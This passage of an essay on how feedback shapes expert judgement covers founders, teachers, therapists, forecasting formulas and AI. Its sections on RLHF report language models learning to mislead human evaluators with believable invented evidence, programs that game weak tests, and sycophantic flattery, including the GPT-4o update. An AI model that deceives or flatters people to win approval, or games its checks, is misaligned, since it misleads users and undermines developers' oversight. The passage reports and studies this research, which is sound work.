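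The CEO effect also doesn't show how well executives do compared with a machine or a simple rule, because it measures only how much they differ from one another. It would be zero if all of them were equally good, however much they contributed, and large if half were competent and half disastrous.

### Two views of executive intuition

McKinsey Quarterly interviewed Kahneman and Klein together after their 2009 paper and asked how much executives should trust their own judgement. Both said that executives should not simply follow a gut feeling, although Kahneman made an exception for decisions under time pressure. They disagreed about how much weight a gut feeling deserves.

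Klein thought that most corporate decisions fall short of high validity but are far more predictable than share prices. In his view, decisions about entering a market, buying a company or investing in research have enough structure for an executive's intuition to be useful. He thought she should treat that intuition as one piece of evidence and then imagine how each option could play out or go wrong.

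Kahneman was more wary when a problem is unique or nearly unique. Surgeons perform similar operations many times and learn what can go wrong, but an executive may feel certain about a product without considering that a rival is already ahead. He also thought that companies tend to select lucky risk-takers as leaders. Early successes lead them and everyone around them to trust their judgement, and the risks they took look like foresight afterwards.

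They also gave different advice about procedure. Kahneman wanted executives to postpone intuition for as long as possible because, for example, an early guess at the price of an acquisition will influence every later estimate. Klein worried that techniques for preventing errors can also prevent insights. Kahneman thought checklists were most useful where validity is low, because they can prevent overconfidence. His list would cover the process, such as whether the information comes from several independent sources. Klein preferred checklists for repetitive tasks like preparing for take-off. He argued that recognising whether a condition on the list applies takes expertise when the situation is ambiguous.

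Kahneman and Klein both recommended Klein's "premortem". Before a project starts, the team imagines that the project has failed disastrously, and each person takes two minutes to write down why. People can then show how clever they are by finding problems instead of defending the plan. Kahneman guessed that a premortem would usually improve a plan but not lead the team to abandon it.

Neither man offered data on the validity of strategic decisions, so the interview does not settle who is right. If Klein is right that these decisions have a moderate amount of structure, some executives' intuitions should beat simple rules over many comparable decisions. A premortem may help in either case, but it covers only the problems a team can think of and provides no feedback from real outcomes.

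### Teaching founders to test their ideas

Founders of small firms can get real feedback sooner, because they can test parts of a business on customers within weeks. *A scientific approach to entrepreneurial decision making* (Camuffo, Cordova and colleagues, 2020) reports the first of a series of randomised trials, in which the founders of 116 Italian start-ups received training. Those taught to behave like scientists performed better and changed to a different idea more often than the control group.

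Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues (2024), in *A scientific approach to entrepreneurial decision-making*, combined this trial with three more. The four trials covered 759 firms in Milan, Turin and London, ranging from new start-ups to more established small companies. Both groups of founders attended the same number of sessions, and each instructor taught both. They learnt to use the same tools, such as customer interviews, surveys and a one-page chart of a business model. The control group could use the tools as they liked. The instructors taught the treated group to use them in four steps:

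1. State a theory of why customers have a problem and why the product would solve it.
2. Derive hypotheses that could turn out to be false.
3. Test them with interviews, surveys or experiments.
4. Use the results to decide whether to continue, change the idea or stop.

One London founder, who sold consumer electronics, believed that his customers did not understand technology and just wanted a solution to a particular problem. He tested this broad strategic belief quickly by advertising some memory cards as solutions for specific devices and the rest as ordinary products, then comparing sales. The cards advertised as solutions sold much better, and memory cards grew to a third of his business.

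Research assistants then telephoned the founders about every four weeks for up to 16 months, or nine months in London. These were the main differences between the groups.

| Outcome | Effect of the scientific training |
|---|---|
| Abandoned the project | 9.8 percentage points more likely |
| Time of abandonment | About 2.7 weeks earlier |
| Changed the core idea exactly once | 8.3 points more likely |
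| Changed it more than twice | 3.7 points less likely |
| Total revenue | €6,999 higher on average |

A change of core idea meant a major change to what the firm offered or who it sold to. Trained founders were more likely to make one such change and less likely to keep changing. The total number of changes did not clearly differ between the groups, so the first trial's finding that trained founders change their ideas more often did not hold in the larger sample.

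Camuffo and colleagues explain this with a model in which a founder continues with an idea only if she thinks its chance of success exceeds some threshold. In the model, training makes founders more doubtful, which raises the threshold, and better at finding promising alternatives. Suppose a founder gives her idea a 30 percent chance and her threshold is 25 percent. If the training raises her threshold to 40 percent, she drops the idea. She then switches to another if she expects its chance of success to reach 40 percent, and otherwise gives up.

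Quitting can be a mistake, and nobody can see how the abandoned projects would have done. A judge who jails a defendant has the same problem. But the founders were randomly assigned to receive the training or not, so researchers can compare the two full groups, including those who quit. The trained founders earned more on average even though more of them had quit, which suggests that they were not giving up too many good businesses.

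However, the revenue result is fragile. Founders across the sample earned €15,753 on average, with a standard deviation of €83,052. Many earned nothing, and one earned almost €1.5 million. In a group of about 380, that one founder would raise the average by roughly €3,900, more than half of the estimated effect. The estimate was positive in all four trials but statistically clear in only one. With this much variation, a simple comparison would need about 2,200 founders in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of €7,000.

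The trials provide good evidence that founders can learn to respond differently to feedback, by abandoning or changing their ideas, but weaker evidence that this increases their revenue. They cannot show whether the training helps with decisions whose results take longer than 16 months to appear. A founder can find out within a week whether customers click on an advertisement, but may have to wait three years to find out whether a larger rival will copy the product.

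### Business plans and vending machines

Tests of AI in business have mostly used outcomes that arrive quickly. *Artificial Intelligence and Strategic Decision Making* (Csaszar, Ketkar and Kim, 2024) drew on a start-up accelerator and a start-up competition, and found that language models could write and evaluate strategies about as well as entrepreneurs and investors. This measures people's opinions of the strategies. Investors' approval helps a founder who needs money, but it is a proxy for whether the business will succeed. If investors share a mistaken belief about what makes a good company, a model whose judgments match theirs will repeat the mistake.

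Researchers can avoid relying on judges by having an AI system run a simulated business. In *Vending-Bench*, Backlund and Petersson (2025) had language models manage a simulated vending machine over a long period, ordering products from suppliers and keeping the machine stocked. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model from the AI company Anthropic, did this well in its best run. In its shortest run, it failed to stock the machine and then treated the problem as a system failure. It searched for a support team that did not exist, emailed executives about an imminent collapse, and announced that the business had closed. When the business kept incurring fees, it sent another emergency email objecting to them.

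The model misinterpreted the feedback it had, including the fees that showed the business was still open, and based further actions on that mistake. Its long-range strategy was not the problem. Someone managing a real vending machine would probably have checked whether the goods had arrived. One bad run by an older model is weak evidence about current systems, but it shows that an early misunderstanding can make a long task fail even when the strategy required is simple.

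*AutoVend* (October 2026) is a newer, harder test with a more informative comparison. Language models manage a network of vending machines supplied from a shared warehouse. Stock earns nothing until it reaches a machine, and every restocking visit costs money. Four of the five models did worse than a rule-based inventory control system.

The result resembles Tetlock's finding that simple rules beat most political experts. But inventory control suits rules particularly well, because the costs are known and past sales help predict future ones. The test therefore shows that most of these models did not fully use patterns that a simpler program could exploit. It does not show how they compare with human managers, or how well they would choose which business to enter.

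A developer can rerun a simulated month with a different decision, which no company can do with a real month. Other recent tests, however, include some of the difficulties that executives face. *AutoVend* describes two of them. In MerchantBench, an AI system runs an online shop and receives some feedback later than the rest. E-Commerce Bench adds several shops with shared stock and delayed payments. Simulated delays still pass quickly in real time, so a system could practise on years of business in much less time. But a trick that made money in the simulator might fail with real suppliers.

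None of this evidence compares human and AI strategists over years of real decisions. Nobody has run the contest between two firms that Barak and Edelman imagined. They doubted that a board would trust an AI chief executive, partly because people already disagree about how to evaluate human ones. The dispute between Fitza and his critics supports them on that point.

For a real comparison, researchers could start with small firms, as in Camuffo and colleagues' trials, and randomly assign some owners to decide for themselves, some to receive AI advice and some to let an AI system decide within agreed limits. If revenues varied as much as they did in those trials, detecting a difference of €7,000 between any two groups would again take about 2,200 firms in each. Researchers would also have to follow the firms for years, including those that closed, and by then newer AI systems would probably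 have replaced the ones in the trial.

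## Teachers, therapists and chatbots: approval as feedback

Students rate their courses every term, and users can rate a chatbot's answer within seconds. But these ratings measure approval, which is only a proxy for how much the students learnt or how good the answer was. Lecturers or chatbot developers who follow a misleading proxy can get worse with practice, and faster feedback then makes them get worse sooner.

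### Student ratings and later courses

At most universities it is hard to tell whether highly rated lecturers teach well, because students choose their lecturers and each lecturer marks her own exams. The US Air Force Academy avoids both problems. It assigns students at random to sections of about 20 in its compulsory courses, and everyone teaching a course uses the same syllabus and exam. In mathematics, each professor marks one question for all the students, so a lenient marker cannot favour her own students. Students must also take later courses that build on the introductory ones. Even humanities students must follow introductory calculus with a second calculus course and six engineering courses.

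Carrell and West (2010), in *Does Professor Quality Matter?*, used the records of 10,534 students at the academy. They estimated how much each introductory calculus professor raised students' results in that course and in the later courses that required it. Both effects were small. A professor one standard deviation above average added about 0.6 percent of the available marks in calculus. Carrell and West then ranked the professors on both effects and on students' ratings of their effectiveness.

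| Rankings compared | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Student ratings and results in the current course | +0.36 |
| Student ratings and results in later courses | −0.31 |
| Results in the current course and in later courses | −0.68 |

The professor whose students did worst in later courses came sixth in the ratings and seventh for results in her own course.

The last correlation in the table probably overstates the conflict. The statistical model behind the rankings implies a correlation of only about −0.15, and Carrell and West could not distinguish the underlying relationship from zero. The safer conclusion is that good results in the current course do not predict good results later. The evidence for a negative link between ratings and later results is somewhat stronger. The link appeared for all six rating questions they report, although three of the results were only marginally significant.

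The calculus exam was objective and the same for everyone, but it was a poor guide to lasting knowledge. Professors saw it in advance and could spend class time on what it would cover. Carrell and West suggest that less experienced professors may have done this, while more experienced ones taught the subject more broadly. The most informative measure was how students did in another course, which also took the longest to obtain.

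Students who took calculus with associate and full professors did worse in that course than students of lecturers, but better in later courses. Lecturers at the academy are mostly younger officers with master's degrees. This result is hard to explain if teachers simply adapt to their ratings, because the most experienced should then have been the worst for later learning. Perhaps the professors had learnt from other feedback, such as seeing what students lacked in advanced courses, or perhaps the academy promotes a different kind of teacher.

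The study therefore shows which teaching earns high ratings, but not how professors respond to those ratings. Ratings can do harm even if professors don't respond to them, because a university that uses them to decide whom to promote may keep the teachers whose students learn least in the long run.

### Therapists who could see their patients' scores

Psychotherapists also receive approval, but a patient may thank them and come back next week without getting any better. Goldberg, Rousmaniere and colleagues (2016), in *Do Psychotherapists Improve With Time and Experience?*, studied a university counselling centre where therapists received more feedback than approval alone. Before every session, patients answered 45 questions about their symptoms, relationships and daily life, and their therapists could see the scores immediately. The study covered 6,591 patients and 170 therapists, and followed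 the therapists for almost five years on average.

In the study by Goldberg and colleagues, patients improved by 0.94 standard deviations, about as much as patients in clinical trials. But therapists' results declined with experience by 0.012 standard deviations a year, or one fewer successful patient in 148. Results trended upward for about 39 percent of therapists and downward for the rest. When Germer and colleagues repeated the analysis on other data in 2022, they mostly found no link between experience and results.

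The therapists did get slightly better at keeping patients beyond the second session, with the odds of a patient leaving earlier falling by about 2 percent a year. Therapists can hardly miss it when a patient doesn't return, so they may have learnt from the feedback that was easiest to notice, although the study did not test this.

The questionnaire measured patients' distress reasonably well, so a misleading proxy cannot fully explain why the therapists did not improve. Noise is probably part of the reason, because patients' improvement varied by about 1.1 standard deviations, while therapists' true averages differed by only about 0.11. A therapist would need about 100 patients before the chance variation in her own average fell to 0.11, and half of the therapists in the study had 19 or fewer. She also could not tell from the scores which of her words or actions had helped.

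Scores may be more useful when somebody helps therapists learn from them. In a later article, also called *Do psychotherapists improve with time and experience?*, Goldberg, Rousmaniere and Wampold describe an agency where supervisors routinely reviewed patients' scores. Every two weeks, staff could also meet an outside consultant to discuss patients who were not improving and choose specific skills to practise. Therapists there improved slightly over time, and the agency's gains did not come only from hiring better therapists. But this was one agency, and something else about it may have caused the improvement.

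Monitoring can also help the current patient without making the therapist more skilled. Therapists tend to overestimate how well they are doing and often fail to notice when treatment is going badly, so a falling score can alert them. *Using Progress Feedback to Enhance Treatment Outcomes*, a review of ten meta-analyses, found small to medium benefits, which were somewhat larger for patients who were not progressing well. However, *Comparing counselling alone versus counselling supplemented with guided use* cites a meta-analysis of 17 trials that found no significant difference in symptoms and rated the trials as weak.

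### Training a chatbot on approval

Developers train chatbots on approval through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which has three steps:

1. People rate a model's answers or choose the better of two.
2. Developers train a reward model to predict these judgements.
3. The chatbot writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely.

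As in the campaign experiments, the reward model replaces people's responses with an automatic score. The reward model may mispredict what people approve of, and people may approve of wrong answers. Developers can often detect a misprediction by reading the answers, because those that exploit it look odd. They are less likely to notice when people approve of wrong answers, because the same answers may convince developers too.

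### More convincing without being more correct

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, studied wrong answers that win approval. They trained one small model to answer two-choice questions about long passages and argue for its answers, and another to write programs. People then judged the models' work from before and after RLHF, without knowing which was which. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes per answer, and 10 engineering and computer science students had ten minutes per program. Both groups earned more for correct judgements.

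In the table, the error rate is the share of all outputs that people misjudged. The false positive rate is the share of wrong outputs that they accepted as correct.

| Task and training score | Change in approval (points) | Error rate before and after | False positive rate before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward model built for this task | +6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, reward model built from general chatbot ratings | +9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
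| Programs, two simple tests | +14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models' work barely became more correct. In the first row, people's error rate after training was worse than chance.

After RLHF, the arguments for wrong answers were more consistent and their invented evidence was more believable. The wrong programs were harder to read, so the students relied more on running their own tests, which the programs often passed. In one example, a program written after RLHF passed all of a student's tests but only 26.8 percent of the full set, compared with 58.3 percent for the program written before RLHF.

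The programming model received no human ratings during training. In a pilot study, students had mostly checked programs with two or three simple tests. Wen and colleagues therefore rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests for each problem, although problems had 34 tests on average. With so few tests, the model could earn a full score without solving the problem.

Wen and colleagues also trained models using feedback on whether their work was correct. These models improved at the tasks and misled people far less often when they were wrong. This is good evidence that the faulty scores caused the problem, rather than reinforcement learning itself.

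The effect may be larger or smaller in other settings. The passages were about 5,000 tokens long, too long for most people to read in three minutes, and the models were small even for 2024. Someone with more time, or with another program to help check the work, might catch more of the errors.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI had a similar problem with a product already in use. Its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, that made the model sycophantic, or too ready to flatter users and agree with them. The updated model also endorsed users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

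OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals, including whether answers are correct, safe and well liked. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes had each looked beneficial alone but together weakened the main signal that had kept sycophancy in check. This was an early assessment, and OpenAI did not publish experiments showing how much each change contributed.

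OpenAI's checks before release missed the problem. Its automated evaluations gave good results, but none tested for sycophancy. In a small trial, users seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway because users had responded well. The trial measured approval partly by the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that the update had added to training, so it was poorly suited to showing where approval and quality differed.

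OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April 2025. By Sunday it could see from early use, including users' comments, that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, a process that took about 24 hours. Users' feedback therefore helped to expose the problem as well as to cause it. Clicking a thumbs-up on one answer is different from looking back on several days of conversations. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

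### Flattery in the models of 2026

Withdrawing one update did not end sycophancy. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested 11 leading models and found that they endorsed users' actions 49 percent more often than people did, even when users described deceiving someone or breaking the law. If people endorsed 40 out of 100 actions, for example, the models would endorse about 60.

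In a 2025 preprint, Cheng and colleagues also report three experiments with 2,405 participants. After a single conversation with a sycophantic AI, people were less willing to take responsibility for a conflict and repair it, but they trusted the AI more. Cheng and colleagues warn that this gives developers a reason to keep models sycophantic. Like students rating their calculus professors, people rating an AI may prefer what serves them less well.

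Other tests measure how easily a model abandons its answer. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) cites an experiment in which ten models changed an average of 46 percent of their answers when asked "are you sure?" That figure overstates the harm because it includes changes from wrong answers to right ones. Some tests count only changes from a right answer to a wrong one, but their scores can still depend on the wording, since a model may respond differently to a user's question than to an assertion.

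None of these measurements shows how much of the flattery comes from training on approval. Some could come from the human writing that models learn from first, which contains plenty of politeness and agreement. Researchers still disagree about the cause. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) measures sycophancy at successive stages of training to find out when it emerges. Wen and colleagues provide stronger evidence about cause because they compared the same models before and after RLHF, but they studied misleading arguments rather than flattery.

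### Searching harder for approval

Approval is often a good guide at first, because people usually prefer good answers to bad ones. The danger comes from rare answers that are bad but extremely pleasing. Learners seldom come across one if they try only a few things, but they will find and adopt one if they search widely.

Suppose, with invented figures, that honest answers have an average quality of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and that people rank them correctly. One answer in 1,000 is a persuasive fabrication with a quality of −3, but people rate it above every honest answer. The table shows what happens when a developer generates a number of answers and keeps the highest-rated one.

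| Answers compared | Chance that the winner is a fabrication | Average quality of the winner |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | +1.5 |
| 100 | 10% | +2.0 |
| 1,000 | 63% | −0.7 |
| 10,000 | More than 99% | −3.0 |

The winner's rating rises with each row of the table, but its quality rises at first and then collapses. This is called over-optimisation of a proxy. Reinforcement learning works differently from picking one answer from many, but it carries the same risk because it makes whatever scored well more likely to appear again.

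A lecturer may try only a few dozen ways of teaching in her career, with one set of ratings per course, which partly protects her from the flaws of approval as feedback. She also has her own idea of good teaching, and colleagues may object if she drops half the syllabus. A model has only the restraints that its developers build into its training, such as the signal that OpenAI believes had been holding back flattery. Developers can also score far more answers than a lecturer teaches lessons, so a flaw in approval that rarely matters for her can dominate what a model learns.

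A chatbot's mistakes can also affect far more people than a lecturer's. A lecturer who wins good ratings by teaching too little affects about 20 students in each section. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, and all of them got the same default personality. Central control also let OpenAI restore the old version in a day, whereas a university cannot restore its lecturers' old habits. But the academy's professors taught in different ways, which allowed Carrell and West to discover what high ratings did not show. A company that gives everyone the same model has to create different versions deliberately and compare them on something other than approval.

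OpenAI said after the withdrawal that it would give much more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. This should help when people come to regret advice they liked at first, but it will help less when they never find out that it harmed them. Someone whose chatbot assured her that she was right in a quarrel may remain satisfied for years, because she never sees what would have happened if she had apologised.

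## How much of the limit lies in the environment

A professional may predict or decide badly because of any of three limits:

- No available cue predicts the outcome, as with a coin flip.
- Feedback is missing or false, as it was on the typhoid ward.
- The learner has a weakness. A person may tire, forget or treat identical cases differently, and a program may fail in situations it has never practised.

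Only unpredictability limits every learner with the same information equally. A forecaster with fresh polls can do better than one without them, but neither talent nor computing power can extract more information from the polls than they contain. Bad feedback harms only those who rely on it. The pneumonia records misled the models but not the doctors, who already knew that asthma was dangerous. One learner's weakness need not matter if another person or a machine can do the job.

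Poor results do not show which limit is responsible. Larrick and Feiler compare weather forecasters with political ones. When meteorologists gave a 90 percent chance of rain, it rained 90 percent of the time, but people who are 90 percent sure of a prediction are typically right only about 70 percent of the time. Weather forecasters have reliable cues and find out within a day whether they were right. Political forecasters have neither.

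Hogarth and colleagues suggest looking at the environment first. In a kind environment, any errors must come from the learner, but in a wicked one they may come from the task, the learner, or both.

### The cases side by side

The table compares seven tasks. Nobody has measured R_e for most of them, so the validity entries are rough judgements. The letters refer to Hogarth and colleagues' types of mismatch. In B, the learning and target settings differ only by chance. In C, the learner sees only part of the target setting. In E, the two settings only partly overlap.

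| Task | Validity | When feedback arrives | Mismatch | Trials open to a person | Trials open to a machine | Who does better |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go | Complete | At the end of each game | C: self-play leaves out some attacks | 20 to 30 official games a year, plus practice | 4.9 million games in three days | Machine, except against attacks designed to beat it |
| Predicting pneumonia deaths | Fairly high | After treatment | E: treatment changes the outcome | One doctor's patients | 14,199 patients' records | No direct comparison |
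| Bail | Low to moderate | Only if the defendant goes free | C: no outcomes for jailed defendants | One judge's cases | A whole city's cases | Algorithm, against 90 percent of judges |
| Political forecasts for the next few months | Moderate | After weeks or months | B for live questions, C for some sets of old ones | About 100 questions a year | 110,000 old questions | Roughly level |
| Political persuasion by text | Low for the features of a message | Within minutes in experiments, rarely in campaigns | Proxy: survey answers for votes | About 10,000 conversations in a canvasser's career | 56,283 scored conversations | Machine |
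| Business strategy | Disputed | After years | C: failed firms disappear | A few major decisions in a career | Any number of simulated months, few real ones | No direct comparison |
| Teaching and answering questions | Unknown | Within seconds for a chatbot, after a term for a lecturer | Proxy: approval for learning or accuracy | A few dozen courses | Many thousands of scored answers | No direct comparison |

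The quality of feedback does not predict which tasks machines do better than people. Machines lead at Go, where feedback is exact, but also in bail decisions, where judges and algorithms learn from records with the same gap. The number of trials does not predict it either. Forecasting systems can practise on about a thousand times as many questions as a volunteer answers in a year, yet they have only matched the best people. In persuasion, AI's lead seems to owe little to scored conversations. The tasks also differ in several ways at once, and seven tasks are too few to show which difference matters.

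### The lens model

The lens model, which developed from Egon Brunswik's work, can separate some of these influences within a single task. Researchers take a set of cases with known outcomes and ask a judge to predict each outcome from a list of cues. They then fit two formulas, each a weighted sum of the cues. One formula predicts the outcome, and the other predicts the judge's answer. The lens model equation relates her accuracy to the two formulas:

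r_a = G·R_e·R_s + C·√(1 − R_e²)·√(1 − R_s²)

*Determinants of linear judgment* (Karelaia and Hogarth, 2007) collected these statistics from 78 papers covering 259 task environments and almost 320,000 judgements. The table defines each symbol and gives its average.

| Symbol | What it measures | Average |
|---|---|---|
| r_a | Accuracy: the correlation between the judge's predictions and the outcomes | 0.55 |
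| R_e | Predictability: the correlation between the outcomes and the best weighted sum of the cues | 0.79 |
| R_s | Consistency: the correlation between the judge's predictions and the weighted sum that best imitates them | 0.80 |
| G | Matching: the correlation between the two formulas' predictions, which is 1 if the judge weights the cues as well as possible | 0.81 |
| C | The correlation between what the two formulas leave unexplained, which is above 0 if the judge uses relevant information that they miss | 0.05 |

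The published article, *Determinants of linear judgment* (2008), covers 249 environments, so its averages may differ slightly.

Suppose R_e is 0.6 and a judge weights the cues well but not perfectly, with G at 0.9. She has no other useful information, so C is 0 and so is the second half of the equation. If her consistency is 0.7, her accuracy is 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.38. If she applied the same weights every time, it would be 0.9 × 0.6 × 1 = 0.54. Perfect weights would add only another 0.06, because 0.6 is the highest accuracy anyone can reach with a weighted sum of these cues.

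Suppose she also notices something useful that the researchers did not record, which raises C to 0.3. With the same consistency of 0.7, her accuracy is now 0.55, slightly higher than the 0.54 she would get by applying her weights perfectly without the extra information. With enough private information, she could even exceed 0.6. The bail judges who beat the algorithm seem to have had this kind of advantage. R_e is therefore a ceiling only for particular cues combined in a particular way, and finding a new cue can raise it.

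### How much the judges lose themselves

Karelaia and Hogarth's averages roughly indicate how much the tasks themselves limited accuracy. If the outcomes had been perfectly predictable, the same judges would have reached an accuracy of about 0.66, the average of G × R_s. Perfect judges would have reached 0.79 on the actual tasks. The judges' own shortcomings therefore reduced their accuracy more than unpredictability did. But about four-fifths of the tasks were laboratory exercises, in which researchers could choose how predictable the outcomes were. The balance may be quite different for elections or start-ups.

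Unpredictability can also make people worse judges. Across 45 sets of field data, judges were more consistent when outcomes were more predictable, with a correlation of 0.52. Perhaps people in unpredictable fields abandon a good rule when it fails by chance, whereas a formula applies the same rule every time. If so, unpredictability both limits how accurate they can be and makes them less consistent. Karelaia and Hogarth found no such link in laboratory studies, so something else about the field settings may explain the field result.

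After allowing for task difficulty, Karelaia and Hogarth found that experts were more consistent than novices but not measurably more accurate. They also found no evidence that people learnt better when told the outcome of each case, although telling them how the cues related to the outcome did help. Accurate feedback on outcomes may therefore not be enough when people have to work out a noisy relation for themselves.

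Accuracy also varies greatly within a single field. *A Critical Meta-Analysis of Lens Model Studies in Human Judgment and Decision-Making* (Kaufmann, Reips and Wittmann, 2013) includes a study in which executives, managers and sales staff predicted a magazine's advertising sales with an accuracy of 0.75. In another business study, professional analysts predicted the returns on securities with an accuracy of only 0.12. Psychologists and case managers who predicted violence among prison inmates had an accuracy of −0.01, no better than guessing. The environment probably limited the analysts, since there are almost no valid cues for predicting share prices. Accuracy alone cannot show whether the prison staff had worthless cues or misused useful ones.

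### Formulas against clinicians

Psychologists were comparing people's predictions with those of formulas long before modern AI. *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996) distinguishes two ways of combining information about a person to make a prediction. In the clinical method, someone thinks the case over informally and perhaps discusses it with colleagues. In the mechanical method, a fixed procedure such as an equation produces the prediction.

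In 1954 Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies that compared predictions by people, mostly clinical psychologists, with predictions by statistical formulas. The outcomes included success at college, reoffending and violence. The formulas used only part of the information the clinicians had, yet they were more accurate in almost every study. Meehl thought this was partly because clinicians ignored how common each outcome was in general.

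In 2000 William Grove and colleagues combined the results of 136 studies, mostly from psychology and medicine, that compared clinicians with formulas. Formulas were more accurate in 63 studies and clinicians in 8, while 65 showed no difference. Formulas had a large advantage in tasks such as predicting suicide attempts, diagnosing throat infections and forecasting who would leave a job.

Clinicians and the formula tied in almost half the studies. A hospital might still prefer the formula in those cases because it is cheaper, but a tie does not show that clinicians lack skill. The review also left out horse races and weather, and experienced horse bettors and weather forecasters are among the best-calibrated experts that psychologists have studied. The tally therefore provides little evidence about the fields where human judgement is strongest.

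Kahneman and Klein point out that none of these studies found clinicians overlooking a highly valid cue. The formulas outperformed the clinicians in noisy or very complex situations, though they were also often wrong. Kahneman and Klein attribute the formulas' advantage to statistical analysis being better at finding weak cues and to formulas using those cues the same way every time.

In 1970 the psychologist Lewis Goldberg showed how much consistency alone can contribute. He asked 29 clinicians to judge from personality tests whether patients were psychotic or neurotic, using a set of 861 patients whose diagnoses came from elsewhere. From each clinician's answers, he built a formula that imitated that clinician. On new cases, the formulas were almost always more accurate than the clinicians they imitated. Each formula contained no medical knowledge that the clinician lacked, and it copied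 the clinician's mistaken weights along with the good ones, but it applied those weights the same way to every case.

Karelaia and Hogarth found the same pattern in their much larger collection, where replacing judges with formulas that imitated them would have raised average accuracy from 0.55 to 0.64. Kaufmann and Wittmann (2016), in *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models*, examined studies in which judges received no feedback, which they consider closer to professional life. The formulas were again more accurate overall, but the gain varied widely from task to task. When psychology students forecast other students' grades, the formulas that imitated them did better by 0.17. When experienced clinicians estimated patients' IQ from an inkblot test, the formulas did worse than the clinicians by about 0.15.

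A loss means that some of the clinicians' apparent inconsistency was useful, because they were drawing on information that the weighted sum left out. Kaufmann and Wittmann found no clear evidence that the gain from using formulas depended on the field or on the judges' expertise, but they found larger gains when the outcome was objective than when it was a test score or someone's opinion.

### A founder's ventures and pooled records

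Finding a weak cue takes many cases. For an 80 percent chance of detecting a correlation r at the usual 5 percent level of significance, the number required is roughly

n ≈ ((1.96 + 0.84) / z)² + 3, where z = ½ ln((1 + r) / (1 − r)).

A correlation of 0.3 takes about 85 cases, and one of 0.1 takes about 780.

Suppose a founder starts five companies, an unusually large number, and the time she spends interviewing customers beforehand correlates at 0.3 with success. There is about a 28 percent chance that her five companies will show a negative correlation instead. With only five cases, the correlation would have to be about 0.96 to meet the same standard of detection, which is so strong that she would hardly need statistics to notice it.

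An investor with records of 5,000 ventures could detect a correlation of about 0.04. This advantage comes from the records and the arithmetic, so both a person with a spreadsheet and an AI system can have it. A founder cannot get the same knowledge from her own career, however talented she is, but she can benefit from it if somebody publishes the results.

Pooling helps only if the records are representative. Suppose, again with invented figures, that an investor wants to know whether new firms should borrow heavily. Of every 100 firms that do, 20 succeed, 30 stay small and 50 close. Of every 100 that do not, 25 succeed, 55 stay small and 20 close. Heavy borrowing lowers the chance of success by 5 percentage points. But the investor's database contains only firms that still exist. In it, 40 percent of heavy borrowers have succeeded (20 of 50), compared with 31 percent of the others (25 of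 80). The table shows what she would typically conclude from databases of different sizes.

| Surviving firms in each group | Estimated effect of heavy borrowing (points) | 95 percent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | +9 | −10 to +27 |
| 500 | +9 | +3 to +15 |
| 5,000 | +9 | +7 to +11 |

With 50 firms in each group, the interval still includes the true effect of −5, and a careful investor would admit that she does not know the effect. With 5,000, she would be confident in a wrong answer, because the extra cases only make her estimate of the wrong quantity more precise. To correct the estimate, she would have to add the firms that closed, perhaps from a public register of companies. An AI system trained on the same database would need those firms too.

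### Whether unpredictable fields protect human experts

Barak and Edelman's argument from chaos suggests that machines have little advantage over people where outcomes are hard to predict. Kahneman and Klein reach almost the opposite conclusion about formulas. They think formulas clearly outperform people when validity is very low, because people miss weak cues or use them inconsistently, and when validity is very high, because a person who could be almost perfect occasionally stops paying attention. Their example of very high validity is automatic transport in airports. In between, cues are strong enough for people such as nurses and fire commanders to learn, and perhaps nobody has recorded them in a form that a formula could use.

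In Karelaia and Hogarth's data, the formulas that imitated judges beat them by more when outcomes were more predictable, which complicates this conclusion. The lens model equation shows why. A judge with G at 0.9 and consistency at 0.7 achieves 63 percent of the accuracy that the cues allow. If R_e is 0.6, her accuracy is 0.22 below that of the best possible formula. If R_e is only 0.2, the gap is 0.07, because neither can predict well.

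Low validity favours formulas as strongly as Kahneman and Klein suppose only if people get a smaller share of the possible accuracy when cues are weak. The field data on consistency give this some support. Suppose both G and consistency fall to 0.5 when R_e is 0.2. The judge's accuracy is then 0.05, a quarter of the formula's. But if each had to pick the better of two candidates, the judge would be right about 52 percent of the time and the formula about 56 percent. In the more predictable field, the figures would be 62 and 70 percent.

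A lead of four percentage points hardly matters for a single choice, but it matters to a bank that makes thousands of loans. Kahneman and Klein cite lending as a low-validity task in which formulas have largely replaced people. Defaults are hard to predict because they are rare. The formulas have made lending decisions fairer, faster and cheaper.

Low validity therefore does little to protect an expert who works without a formula from being outperformed by one. If no cue predicts the outcome, a formula cannot beat her, but she cannot beat a coin toss either, so her clients have little reason to pay for her predictions. If weak cues exist and somebody has recorded enough similar cases, she is easier to beat, at least in relative terms, than an expert in a more regular field. Barak and Edelman's human executives would avoid this problem by using the formulas themselves. They could then add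 information that the formulas lack and watch for changes that make the formulas obsolete. Kahneman and Klein agree that formulas need such supervision, but they cite evidence that people become less vigilant once a formula makes the decisions.

Long-range strategy is different because comparable cases are scarce. Detecting a correlation of 0.2 takes about 190 cases, and few boards could find 190 ten-year plans for similar firms in similar markets, with the failures included. Without them, nobody can build a reliable formula, but an executive could not have learnt such weak cues from a handful of her own decisions either. The lack of records, rather than her own skill, keeps a formula from outperforming her. A system that had learnt enough about strategy in some other way could still do so.

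## How people and machines learn without a checker

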